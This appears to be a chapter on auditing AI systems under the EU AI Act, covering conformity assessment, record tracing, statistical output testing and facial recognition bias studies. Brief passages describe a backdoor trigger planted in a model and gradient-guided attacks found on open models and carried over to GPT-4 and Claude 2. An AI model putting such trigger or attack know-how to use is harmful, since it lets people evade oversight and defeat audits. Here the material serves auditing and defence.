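3. Under point 4.4, it can demand further evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
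4. Under point 4.5, it gets access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, if it needs them to assess conformity. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and it must make a reasoned request.

Data comes well before parameters in this order, which suits the screening example, where the auditor needs the data more. The auditor could propose the same order to the supplier, since test records are easier to ask for when the law treats access to the parameters as a last resort.

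Annex VII does not define "insufficient". On a narrow reading, a notified body may ask for the parameters only if no other method could settle the question. On a broader reading, it may ask once the methods it has tried leave a reasonable doubt. The wording slightly favours the broader reading, because it requires that "reasonable" means "have proven" insufficient, which refers to what happened when the body tried them. On either reading, speed alone does not justify going straight to the parameters.

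Suppose a notified body is assessing a system that identifies people in railway stations. It can check whether the system makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people by running photographs through it, so it has no case for requesting access to the model's parameters. It has a much stronger case when it wants to rule out a hidden trigger planted in the model, such as a pattern on a cap that makes the system ignore whoever wears it. Article 15 requires protection against this kind of tampering, and the body could test patterns for years without finding the right one.

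A good request would name the requirement in doubt, list the tests already done, and explain which analysis of the parameters would resolve the doubt. The body might need very little access. For example, if it only suspects that the model on sale differs from the one it tested, the provider can compute a digital fingerprint of each file in front of the assessors, who then compare the fingerprints.

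The annex does not say who decides whether a request for access is justified. The provider receives the request and may object because access is subject to trade secrets law, even though notified bodies are bound by strict confidentiality. But the provider needs a certificate, and the notified body may issue one only if the system conforms. If the provider's refusal leaves conformity in doubt, the body may withhold the certificate, and the provider can then appeal under a procedure that Article 44 requires. In practice, the notified body probably makes the final decision, provided it is willing to displease the provider, which pays its fees.

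That condition is a weakness, since providers choose their notified body and pay its fees. The Act limits shopping around by requiring applicants to declare that they have not applied to another body at the same time, and by requiring notified bodies to report refusals to the authority that designated them. For some biometric systems, if the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment. It entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, though the provider still pays the fees.

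A notified body's work continues after approval. Point 5 gives it access to the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems. It must periodically audit whether the provider still follows its approved procedures, and it may retest the system during these audits. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products, though the body can renew them after a reassessment. If a body refuses a certificate because the training data was inadequate, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying.

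### Tracing a claim through the records

Most of a conformity assessment is reading records, whichever procedure applies. The auditor takes a claim from the documentation and traces it back through the test plan, the data and the result to the person who approved it.

Among other things, Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the training data, including where it came from and how it was labelled. The documentation must explain why the chosen performance measures are appropriate and give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is intended to be used. It must also include test logs, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and a list of relevant changes over the system's life. Small and medium-sized providers may give this information in a simplified form, so their files may contain less to trace.

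Suppose the supplier of the screening system still refuses to hand over the model but lets the auditor read its test records. The auditor starts with the promise that the system screens out no more than 5 per cent of suitable applicants.

| Record | What it contains | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 4.6 per cent in the documentation, "no more than 5" in the brochure | Do both mean the same thing by "suitable" and "screened out"? |
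| Test plan | An applicant is suitable if two of three recruiters would invite them, and screened out if they score below 40 | Who chose 40, and when? |
| Data | 1,060 suitable applications from earlier customers | How many were for warehouse jobs? |
| Result | 46 of 1,000 scored below 40 | What happened to the other 60? |
| Sign-off | The head of data science approved version 2.3 on 20 March | Which version did customers get? |

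The arithmetic is correct, since 46 out of 1,000 is 4.6 per cent. According to the log, the program could not read the other 60 files, so the testers left them out. In normal use an unreadable CV gets a score of 0, so the applicant is screened out. If the testers had counted those 60, the figure would have been 106 out of 1,060, or 10 per cent.

The average also combines different error rates for different jobs. Of the 1,000 applications in the result, 920 were for office jobs and 80 for warehouse jobs. The system screened out 30 office applicants (about 3 per cent) and 16 warehouse applicants (20 per cent). Even with only 80 applications, a true error rate of 5 per cent would hardly ever produce 16 mistakes. The 20 per cent figure is the relevant one for a logistics company that hires warehouse staff.

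The supplier retrained the system in April and released it to customers as version 2.4, but the file contains no test of that version. Retraining can require a new conformity assessment, unless the supplier planned the change in advance and described it in the documentation. The auditor should read the list of planned changes closely, because an entry such as "periodic improvement of the model" could cover almost any change.

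The cut-off of 40 is also questionable. The logistics company's recruiters invited only 180 of 1,000 applicants, mostly from the top of the ranking, so a suitable applicant with a score of 60 might well not have been invited but would have counted as a success in the supplier's test.

So far the auditor has worked backwards from the claim to check whether the records support it. This will not reveal a test that the supplier left out of the file. To find one, the auditor has to start from a list compiled independently of the documentation, such as the bills for computing time, and check that every test on it appears in the file. Here the bills show a test run in February that the documentation omits. In that test the cut-off was 50, and the system screened out 81 of the same 1,000 applicants. The team then lowered the cut-off to 40 and ran the test again. There may have been a good reason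 for this, but a result is much weaker evidence when the cut-off was changed after a first test than when it was fixed in advance.

The auditor also needs to check whether the individual records are genuine, for example by picking 30 of the 1,060 applications at random and asking for the original CV, the three recruiters' marks and the logged score for each. If a tenth of the records were wrong, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should choose the sample and ask to see the records the same day, because a supplier with a fortnight to prepare can alter them.

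Interviews help to explain what the records leave out. The auditor might ask the tester why the cut-off moved and, separately, ask the head of data science what result would have stopped the release. If the head of data science has never heard of the February test, the signature on the report is weaker evidence than it seemed. The recruiters who marked the applications can say whether they saw the system's scores first. If they did, their agreement with the system is worthless as evidence. People misremember and protect colleagues, so an interview is usually better for showing the auditor where to look than for proving anything by itself.

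Other contradictions are easy to check. A report may be dated before the test it describes ended, two documents may give different sample sizes, or a labelling guide may describe categories that do not appear in the data.

Bias tests that use data on ethnicity, health or religion are harder to audit. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, lets providers process such data to detect bias only if other data would not do. Providers must not let other parties access the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A hired auditor may therefore see a table of error rates by ethnic group but be unable to check the records behind it. The rule is also hard to reconcile with a notified body's right to full access to the testing data. The auditor can still check the method, the code that produced the table and the provider's record of why it needed the data.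 Sex is not in this protected category, so these restrictions do not affect the comparison of men and women in the screening example.

To forge all of these records, a supplier would have to make the logs, bills, emails and signatures consistent and keep several employees to the same story. Carelessness and selective reporting are more likely than forgery, and tracing is good at finding both. Even a flawless set of records proves only that the supplier ran the test it described and got the result it reported, so the auditor must still judge whether it was the right test.

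### What audits of records have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and management, published a review in May 2022 of nine government algorithms, ranging from simple rules to learned models. The auditors assessed them against a 2021 framework that covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and general IT controls, such as limits on who can log in and make changes.

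Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Problems among the other six included poor control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias, and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access. The police, for example, did not check for bias in the system they used to forecast where and when crime was likely.

An auditor can find most of these problems without opening a model. If nobody has checked for bias, there will be no record of a check and no employee who can describe one. The Court also has a legal right to government information, which the hired auditor in the example lacks. The Court chose the nine algorithms deliberately, so six in nine is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate for Dutch government algorithms in general.

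In October 2024 the Court published a broader survey, in which 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. The figures were self-reported, and many of the systems were experiments. The survey did not repeat the 2022 audit of six algorithms, so it cannot show whether they had improved, but it suggests that an auditor will often find no risk assessment to examine.

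Documents can also mislead a notified body. The AI Act takes its system of notified bodies from EU product law. That system failed badly in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the firm's quality system and visited regularly. But it announced its visits, and the firm hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010.

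A German patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the firm's wrongdoing. Like the computing bills in the screening example, the invoices would have provided a check on the file prepared for the inspectors, because the people who prepared the file did not write them. The EU Court of Justice held in that case, *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules then in force to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones, so a notified body that assesses biometric systems would have to decide for itself whether to carry them out.

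### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

Auditors need definite criteria to check a system against, but most of the Act's requirements don't have a harmonised standard yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the delays. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the new one of August 2025. The delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

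*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, identifies the first standard as EN 18286:2026 and reports that the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, so an auditor can use it to check whether a supplier has a proper procedure for approving test results, but not whether a particular 5 per cent error rate is acceptable. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the other standards were still in development.

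Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which a standard on quality management does not cover. They will therefore need a notified body until more standards appear or the Commission adopts its own specifications under Article 41. Providers of recruitment systems will assess themselves whether or not any standards exist.

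If a provider has not applied a harmonised standard, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail how it met the requirements. The auditor of the screening system would therefore have to judge the supplier's own criteria as well as its results. That takes more expertise than checking compliance with a standard, and it leaves more room for dispute, because the supplier can argue that its definition of accuracy is as good as the auditor's.

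There is a dispute about how openly standards should be written. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies that sell AI systems can take part in this work and have an interest in requirements that are easy to meet. Auditors also need access to the finished standards. Standards organisations normally sell their standards, but in 2024 the EU Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

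Notified bodies are also late, and the European Parliament and Council gave the slow creation of national systems for conformity assessment as another reason for the amendment. The amendment includes two measures to reduce the delay. A body that applies for designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application, where the product law provides for one. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products before receiving a separate designation, if the authorities have already confirmed that the bodies meet certain conditions on independence and competence.

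Those existing bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. The article sets only a deadline for applying, but a recital describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months, which would end it on the same day. If that reading is right, a body whose application was still pending in February 2028 could not assess anything while manufacturers were preparing for the duties that begin in August.

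Each notified body is designated only for certain types of system, so the number of bodies will not be a good guide to capacity. The amendment added a list of codes to identify these types. Separate codes cover identifying people remotely, sorting them into categories and recognising emotions, and others cover the technology, such as systems that process text, images or sound. A manufacturer needs a body with the right combination of codes, and can check this in the Commission's public database of notified bodies.

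### Whether self-assessment can be trusted

The most obvious objection to internal control is that the provider judges documents it wrote itself. It also has a product to sell and a release date to meet, and it usually believes the product works. Writing about the 2021 draft, Mökander and colleagues mainly wanted the Act to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen institutional safeguards for assessments based on internal checks. The final Act kept internal control for recruitment, and many of the criteria are still vague because the standards are missing.

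Defenders of the procedure can point to the penalties. A provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving misleading information to an authority or a notified body carries a separate fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a supplier with a turnover of 20 million euros would risk at most 600,000 euros for breaking its duties. Even that gives whoever signs the declaration a good reason to see the test report first.

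A fine deters only if someone is likely to discover the breach. Nobody outside the company has to read a recruitment provider's file before release, and authorities will open only some files afterwards, so a supplier may reasonably expect that nobody will ever look at its February test. Fines probably discourage outright lies more than they discourage generous definitions, since it is hard to prove that a company knew its cut-off was too low.

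The better argument for internal control is that insiders can see more. The supplier's own auditor can talk to the tester informally and could find the omitted February test in an afternoon, while an outsider might not know there were computing bills to ask for. The auditor would then report the finding to the supplier's management, who could fix the problem before anyone lost a job offer. Management could also ignore the finding, and neither the logistics company nor its applicants would learn of it.

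A supplier can reduce this problem by paying an independent firm to check its file. The Act does not require this for recruitment systems, and the firm's report would not replace the supplier's own assessment. The report would still be more useful to a buyer than the declaration alone, as long as it states what the firm was allowed to see. Before it renews the contract, the logistics company could ask for such a report and for the error rate for warehouse applicants in the version it uses.

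## Testing a system through its inputs and outputs

An auditor can measure the screening system's error rate for warehouse applicants using only the logistics company's account, without waiting for the supplier to provide the figure. The auditor first settles what the claim means and which people it covers, then assembles test applications, submits them, and calculates the error rate and its margin of error.

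### Settling the claim first

An auditor who sees the scores before defining a failure can usually find a definition that gives the answer the client wants. So before submitting anything, the auditor writes down what the supplier's promise of "no more than 5 per cent" will mean in the test. The auditor keeps the definitions from the supplier's own test, so the supplier can hardly object. Two of three recruiters decide who is suitable, and the cut-off is 40. The auditor adds that the claim must hold for warehouse jobs alone. Because the company rarely invites anyone who scores just above 40, the auditor also decides in advance to report a second figure, with the cut-off at 60.

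The choice of fairness measure can decide whether a system is judged fair. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, argued that the tool was discriminatory because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group.

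Both claims can be true. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the tool flags reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those it does not flag. The tool must therefore flag 750 people in the first group and 250 in the second. Among people who do not reoffend, it flags 300 of 500 in the first group (60 per cent) and 100 of 700 in the second (14 per cent). More testing would not settle which measure is right, so the auditor has to choose one and defend that choice before testing begins.

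### Choosing and running the test cases

Last year's 1,000 applications are the obvious test material because they came from the kind of people the system scores. The company's recruiters have already seen the system's scores, so the auditor hires three recruiters from elsewhere to judge which applicants were suitable. If each recruiter spends four minutes on each application, the work takes 200 hours in total and will probably be the most expensive part of the test. Suppose they judge 300 of the warehouse applicants suitable.

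Last year's records may include too few applicants of some kinds to test how the system treats them. The auditor can write extra applications to fill these gaps, but invented CVs tend to be tidier than real ones, so the report should give the results for invented applications separately.

The auditor submits the 300 applications on one day, through a test account so that no recruiter mistakes them for new candidates. The auditor keeps each file and records its score, the time and the system version. Twenty of the applications are submitted twice to check whether the same application can get different scores. The auditor also counts applications the system cannot read, which the supplier's own test left out.

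### What the result supports

Suppose the system scores 48 of the 300 suitable applicants below 40, which is 16 per cent. Another year's applicants would give a slightly different figure. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a rate p measured on n cases, the approximate margin on either side is:

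margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 300), or about 4 percentage points. The interval runs from 12 to 20 per cent, far above the promised 5 per cent, so the claim is false for warehouse applicants like these.

A result of 12 mistakes in 300 would be harder to interpret. The observed rate is 4 per cent, but the interval runs from about 2 to 6 per cent, so the true rate could still be above 5. To support the supplier's claim, the auditor needs a result that would be unlikely if the true rate were 5 per cent. At that rate, the system would make 8 or fewer mistakes in only about 3 per cent of such tests, and 9 or fewer in about 6.5 per cent. The customary threshold for "unlikely" is 5 per cent, so the test supports the claim only if the system makes at most 8 mistakes.

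The formula does not work when the auditor observes no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose the auditor is testing how often the system fails to read a legible CV, and it reads all 300 test CVs. A system with a failure rate of p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For n clean tests, this upper bound is close to 3/n, so a claim of "below 0.1 per cent" would take about 3,000 clean tests.

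The bound assumes that the 300 CVs are independent cases. If the auditor made them by changing the phone number on 30 originals, the test provides little more evidence than 30 cases would, and the bound is nearer to 10 per cent. The interval also accounts only for random variation in the sample. If the recruiters' judgements were poor, or next year's applicants are very different, the true error rate could lie well outside it.

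### Comparing groups

Comparing the scores of men and women is cheaper, because nobody has to judge who was suitable. Suppose the supplier provides scores from several customers, and 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women score at least 70. The selection rates are 30 and 24 per cent. The difference is 6 points and the ratio is 0.80. The margin for a difference combines the uncertainty of both rates:

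margin = 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) = 0.039

The margin of error is 3.9 points, so the interval for the difference runs from 2.1 to 9.9 points. The same rates in groups of other sizes support different conclusions.

| People in each group | 95% interval for the difference | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.7 to 14.7 points | 0.58 to 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 to 9.9 points | 0.69 to 0.93 |
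| 5,000 | 4.3 to 7.7 points | 0.75 to 0.85 |

With 200 people in each group, the interval includes zero, so chance alone could explain the gap, though it probably could not with 1,000 in each. A common American yardstick, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Even 5,000 people in each group would not show whether the system's ratio is below 0.8, so an auditor can be confident that women score lower without knowing whether the system passes the rule.

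In the logistics company's own figures, recruiters invited 20 per cent of 600 men and 15 per cent of 400 women. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.7, which only just excludes zero.

A result that is "not statistically significant" does not prove equal treatment, though people often read it that way. If the true gap were 6 points, a test with 200 people in each group would miss it almost three times in four. The auditor would need about 850 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Reporting the confidence interval avoids the misreading, because a range of −2.7 to 14.7 points shows that the gap could be large.

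Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. If an auditor makes ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level and no real differences exist, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. A stricter standard for each comparison reduces this risk, but the auditor will then miss more real differences.

### Changing one detail at a time

An auditor can use a paired test to find out what in the applications caused a gap between men's and women's scores, since the gap alone doesn't show the cause. The auditor takes 400 real CVs, adds a two-year career break to a copy of each, and submits both versions.

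Suppose the break lowers the score by an average of 3.1 points across 400 CVs, and the drop has a standard deviation of 8 points. The margin of error is 1.96 × 8 / √400, or 0.8 points, so the interval is 2.3 to 3.9 points. Comparing 400 people who had a break with 400 others who did not would be less precise, because the people would also differ in other ways. If their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would be 2.8 points, and matching the precision of the paired test would take about twelve times as many people.

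The auditor can also count the pairs in which the break changed the outcome. If 24 CVs fall below 40 only with the break and 6 only without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A split at least that uneven would happen in about one in 700 tests if the break made no difference.

Changing one detail of a job application while holding everything else fixed is difficult. To add a two-year career break without shortening the applicant's experience, the auditor has to move the earlier jobs back by two years, which makes the applicant look older. A second test that changes only the school-leaving date would show how much apparent age matters. Names pose a similar problem because a first name can suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as sex.

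A paired test on names can also fail to detect that a system disadvantages women. The small model described earlier ignores names, so swapping "Anna" for "Peter" would never change a score. Women would still score lower on average because they have spent more time out of work. The auditor therefore needs the group comparison as well, to measure the gap. A paired test that varies time out of work can then trace part of the gap to career breaks.

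### Stress tests and searching for failures

Random samples contain few unusual cases, and those may be the ones the system handles worst. In a stress test, the auditor chooses inputs at the edges of the system's intended use. For warehouse jobs, these might include a CV in Polish, a CV listing a foreign forklift licence or twenty short agency contracts in three years, or a phone photograph of a paper CV.

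The test results do not give the overall failure rate, because the auditor chose difficult cases on purpose. To work out how much a weakness matters, the auditor needs to know how common such cases are. For example, if the system cannot read 11 of 50 photographed CVs (22 per cent) and 3 per cent of applicants send photographs, the problem affects about 0.7 per cent of all applicants. That share is small, but these applicants may well be the people who have no computer.

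An auditor can also use each answer to choose the next query. Suppose an applicant passes with no career break and fails with one of 64 months. The auditor tries 32 months, then 16 or 48 depending on the result, and after six queries finds the shortest break, in whole months, that makes the applicant fail. This assumes that a longer break never raises the score, which the auditor can check with a few extra queries. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers have studied fairness audits as "active learning" problems, in which the auditor tries to learn as much as possible from a limited number of queries.

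Adaptive searches find failures quickly, but they make it harder to estimate how common failures are. An auditor who finds 30 failures in 200 searched cases can infer very little about the failure rate among ordinary applicants, and so should keep a separate random sample for estimating it. The auditor should also set the size of that sample in advance. Checking for a significant result at five evenly spaced points, and stopping as soon as one appears, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5 to about 14 per cent. Some statistical methods correct for repeated checks, but the auditor has to choose one before starting.

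### Surrogate models and feature attributions

After thousands of queries, an auditor may want a general description of how the system behaves. One option is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the system's scores. For a single score, the most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which divides the score among the details of the application.

Suppose the contract allows 5,000 test applications. The auditor uses 4,000 to fit a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the CV, and keeps 1,000 to check it. The tree and the system agree on whether an applicant scores above 40 in 920 of those 1,000 cases. That is useful, but the auditor still needs to examine the other 80. If 60 of them are people with foreign qualifications, the tree is unreliable for predicting how the system treats that group.

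Even a surrogate that closely matches the system's outputs would not show how the system works. Older applicants usually have more experience, so a decision tree that uses age might agree with the system as often as one that uses experience. The auditor could try to separate the two with paired tests, but many different calculations can still produce nearly the same scores. A good surrogate is also a rough copy of the product, so the supplier may object unless the contract clearly permits it.

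Feature attributions have a similar weakness. In a small example, an applicant with neither a forklift licence nor warehouse experience scores 40, an applicant with only one of them scores 50, and an applicant with both scores 80. The licence's share of the extra 40 points depends on the order in which the auditor adds the two features. The licence adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if experience comes first. Shapley values, a popular method named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, average over every possible order and give each feature 20 points.

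The sum is correct, but the licence never adds 20 points to anyone's score. A system that simply gave 20 points for each qualification would produce the same attribution for this applicant, but it would score someone with only a licence at 60 instead of 50. The attribution also depends on the starting point, which here is an applicant with neither qualification. With 20 details there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually tests a sample, including some that no real applicant would submit.

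Surrogates and attributions are therefore best used to suggest what to test next. If an attribution points to career breaks, the auditor can run the paired test and report its result instead of the attribution. To find out which calculation produces the effect, the auditor would need access to the model's internals.

### Sealed tests of face recognition

Developers of face recognition software have let outside laboratories test their programs for years without handing over the source code. They send NIST, the US standards institute, a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions that people can barely read. NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developers never see, so nobody can tune the program to them. By contrast, the screening system's auditor has only black-box access through an account, so the supplier's servers receive every test application.

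*FRTE Demographics* explains how NIST measures differences between groups. For false matches, NIST sets each program's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs of different people overall. It then calculates the rate separately for 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Both people in a pair come from the same group, which makes the test harder than comparing strangers at random. The published results include the worst group's rate divided by the best group's.

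To measure how often face recognition algorithms miss a match, NIST compares airport immigration photographs with good portraits. A gap between groups in missed matches may come from how the photographs were taken. Poor lighting can hide the features of someone with dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera photographs very tall people at an angle. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. In a 2019 study, NIST found differences between demographic groups in most of the algorithms it tested.

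*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports tests of Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database for faces from crime investigations. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 police custody images, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

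When the software simply returned the most similar faces, it put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. An auditor who ran only this test would have found almost perfect accuracy for every group. The differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold, so that the software returned only faces above a certain similarity score.

| Group | False matches at threshold 0.8 | Correct matches at threshold 0.9 |
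|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly returned someone in almost one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database. This is not visible in the figure for all Black people, because Black men had very few false matches. At 0.9 there were no false matches in the test, but the software missed 17 per cent of the Black men it should have found. The auditor therefore has to know which threshold the police use and which kind of mistake does more harm. NIST warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities, so a threshold of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a match. A threshold for one program also cannot be carried over to another.

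Each group's share of the errors also depends on whom the police search for. With a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37 per cent of the people the software wrongly ranked first. When the laboratory adjusted the searches to match the sex and ethnicity of people the police arrest, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent and White men's rose from 4 to 29 per cent.

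The Home Office published these results in December 2025. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women and different results across racial groups. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, heard about the bias only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

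### How few errors can decide a rating

The National Physical Laboratory's latest published test, reported in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), shows how much test results can depend on a few people. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts police to possible matches. The laboratory used video from 2022 in which the same 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among real crowds.

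At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers on the watchlist. The rate ranged from 86 per cent for White men to 94 per cent for Black men, a difference that was not statistically significant. It varied slightly more by date and place, from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus.

The test produced only seven false alerts with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, and the laboratory used these to estimate a rate of 1 in 5,700 for a more realistic list of 18,000. It found no significant difference between groups and rated the software equitable at this threshold. But all seven alerts came from three people, and the published averages imply that one Black woman caused five of them. The laboratory notes that these numbers are too small to reveal a difference between groups.

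At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten people, and the differences became significant. For Black women, the estimated rate with 18,000 faces was 0.267 per cent, or about 1 in 375. Police guidance suggests staying below 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory rated this setting not equitable. At 55, the same calculation gives a rate of about 1 in 1,200 for Black women, but the uncertainty is so large that the true rate could easily be worse than 1 in 1,000. The "equitable" rating at 55 therefore partly reflects a lack of evidence.

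At 63 there were no false alerts. Sixty Black women took part, and the n in the 3/n rule is the number of women, not the number of walks, because ten walks by the same woman are not independent. Up to about 5 per cent of Black women could therefore still be prone to false alerts with the largest watchlist. To narrow that range, the laboratory would need to recruit more Black women.

The same caution applies to the program that will replace Cognitec's. In the laboratory's test, Idemia's software found every person it should have and produced no false matches in any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said accurately that some settings showed no significant variation between groups. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using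 facial recognition technology* (2026) described a new algorithm for searching recorded images, available to forces from 2027, as proven to be "without bias", which no test of this size can prove.

In the same announcement, the government promised to make clear that police technology must undergo independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. South Wales Police, which lost the *Bridges* case for failing to check its software, has since had such a test done. A legal duty to test would be more useful if it also set the minimum number of people in each group.

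### How banks check models they cannot open

Banks have long bought models whose code the seller keeps secret, such as models that estimate which borrowers will default. Becker's *Black box blues* describes a dispute in which American banks, under pressure from the Federal Reserve, asked vendors to open up their models and the vendors largely refused.

With the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, acknowledges that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. The regulators still expect the bank, or someone it hires, to validate the product. The bank should understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and keep comparing its outputs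 with what happens.

Older material from the FDIC, one of the three regulators, lists more specific checks. The vendor provides its test results and documents the model's limits. The bank then runs a sensitivity analysis on the model, varying the inputs to see how the output changes, and benchmarks it against another model.

The logistics company could use the same benchmark. The auditor writes a simple rule that ranks warehouse applicants by experience and forklift licence, then checks whether the system identifies the 300 suitable applicants better than the rule does. If it does not, the company is paying for a secret model when a clerk could apply the rule instead. Comparing scores with real outcomes is as hard for a bank as for an employer, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

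The American guidance is most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and a bank that departs from it will not face criticism for that alone. It also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a screening system built on a language model even if a bank bought one. In the UK, the Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) applies to models a bank buys as well as those it builds. The consultancy Grant Thornton, in *Model risk management working with third party vendors*, reads this as requiring banks to validate a vendor's model to their in-house standard and to verify the data and assumptions behind it. A bank can validate the model largely through its inputs and outputs, but it needs the vendor's help to verify the data and assumptions.

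## What tests of outputs miss

The auditor in the screening example now knows that the system scores 16 per cent of suitable warehouse applicants below the cut-off, but not why. A test of 300 applications also cannot rule out a fault that affects one applicant in 50,000.

### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that gaps like these make black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. They wrote in early 2024, when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had worked only with queries and a few documents. Their examples include GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the evidence is now mostly of historical interest, but their reasoning does not depend on those models.

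The first concern is that tests of outputs can miss rare failures. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Suppose the screening system gives a very high score to any CV that contains one particular odd five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases. An auditor who submitted 5,000 test applications a day for a century would almost certainly never find the right one.

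Someone with the parameters can search much faster by using a gradient, which shows how quickly the output changes as each input number changes. For the tiny scoring model described earlier, the gradient is 4 points per year of experience and −6 points per year out of work. An auditor without the parameters can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time, but this takes about 10,000 queries per search step for a model with 10,000 input numbers. With the parameters, a computer can calculate the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

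Gradients are harder to use on text, because a word cannot change by a small amount. Researchers work around this by using the gradient to pick promising word changes and then testing them. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by searching on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. If the screening system were adapted from an open-weight model, the auditor could do the same knowing only that model's name. None of these searches is certain to find a hidden fault, and some faults are easier to find by altering the numbers inside the model than by altering the input.

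Auditors also can't identify the cause of a known fault just by querying the system. Before the screening model scores a CV, other software extracts the text, and afterwards a fixed rule may deduct points for a missing licence. If applicants with foreign qualifications score low, any of these parts could be the cause, and the auditor cannot test them separately from outside. The remedy depends on which part is at fault, and a supplier that doesn't know may just train the model on the examples that went wrong, which can leave the problem in place.

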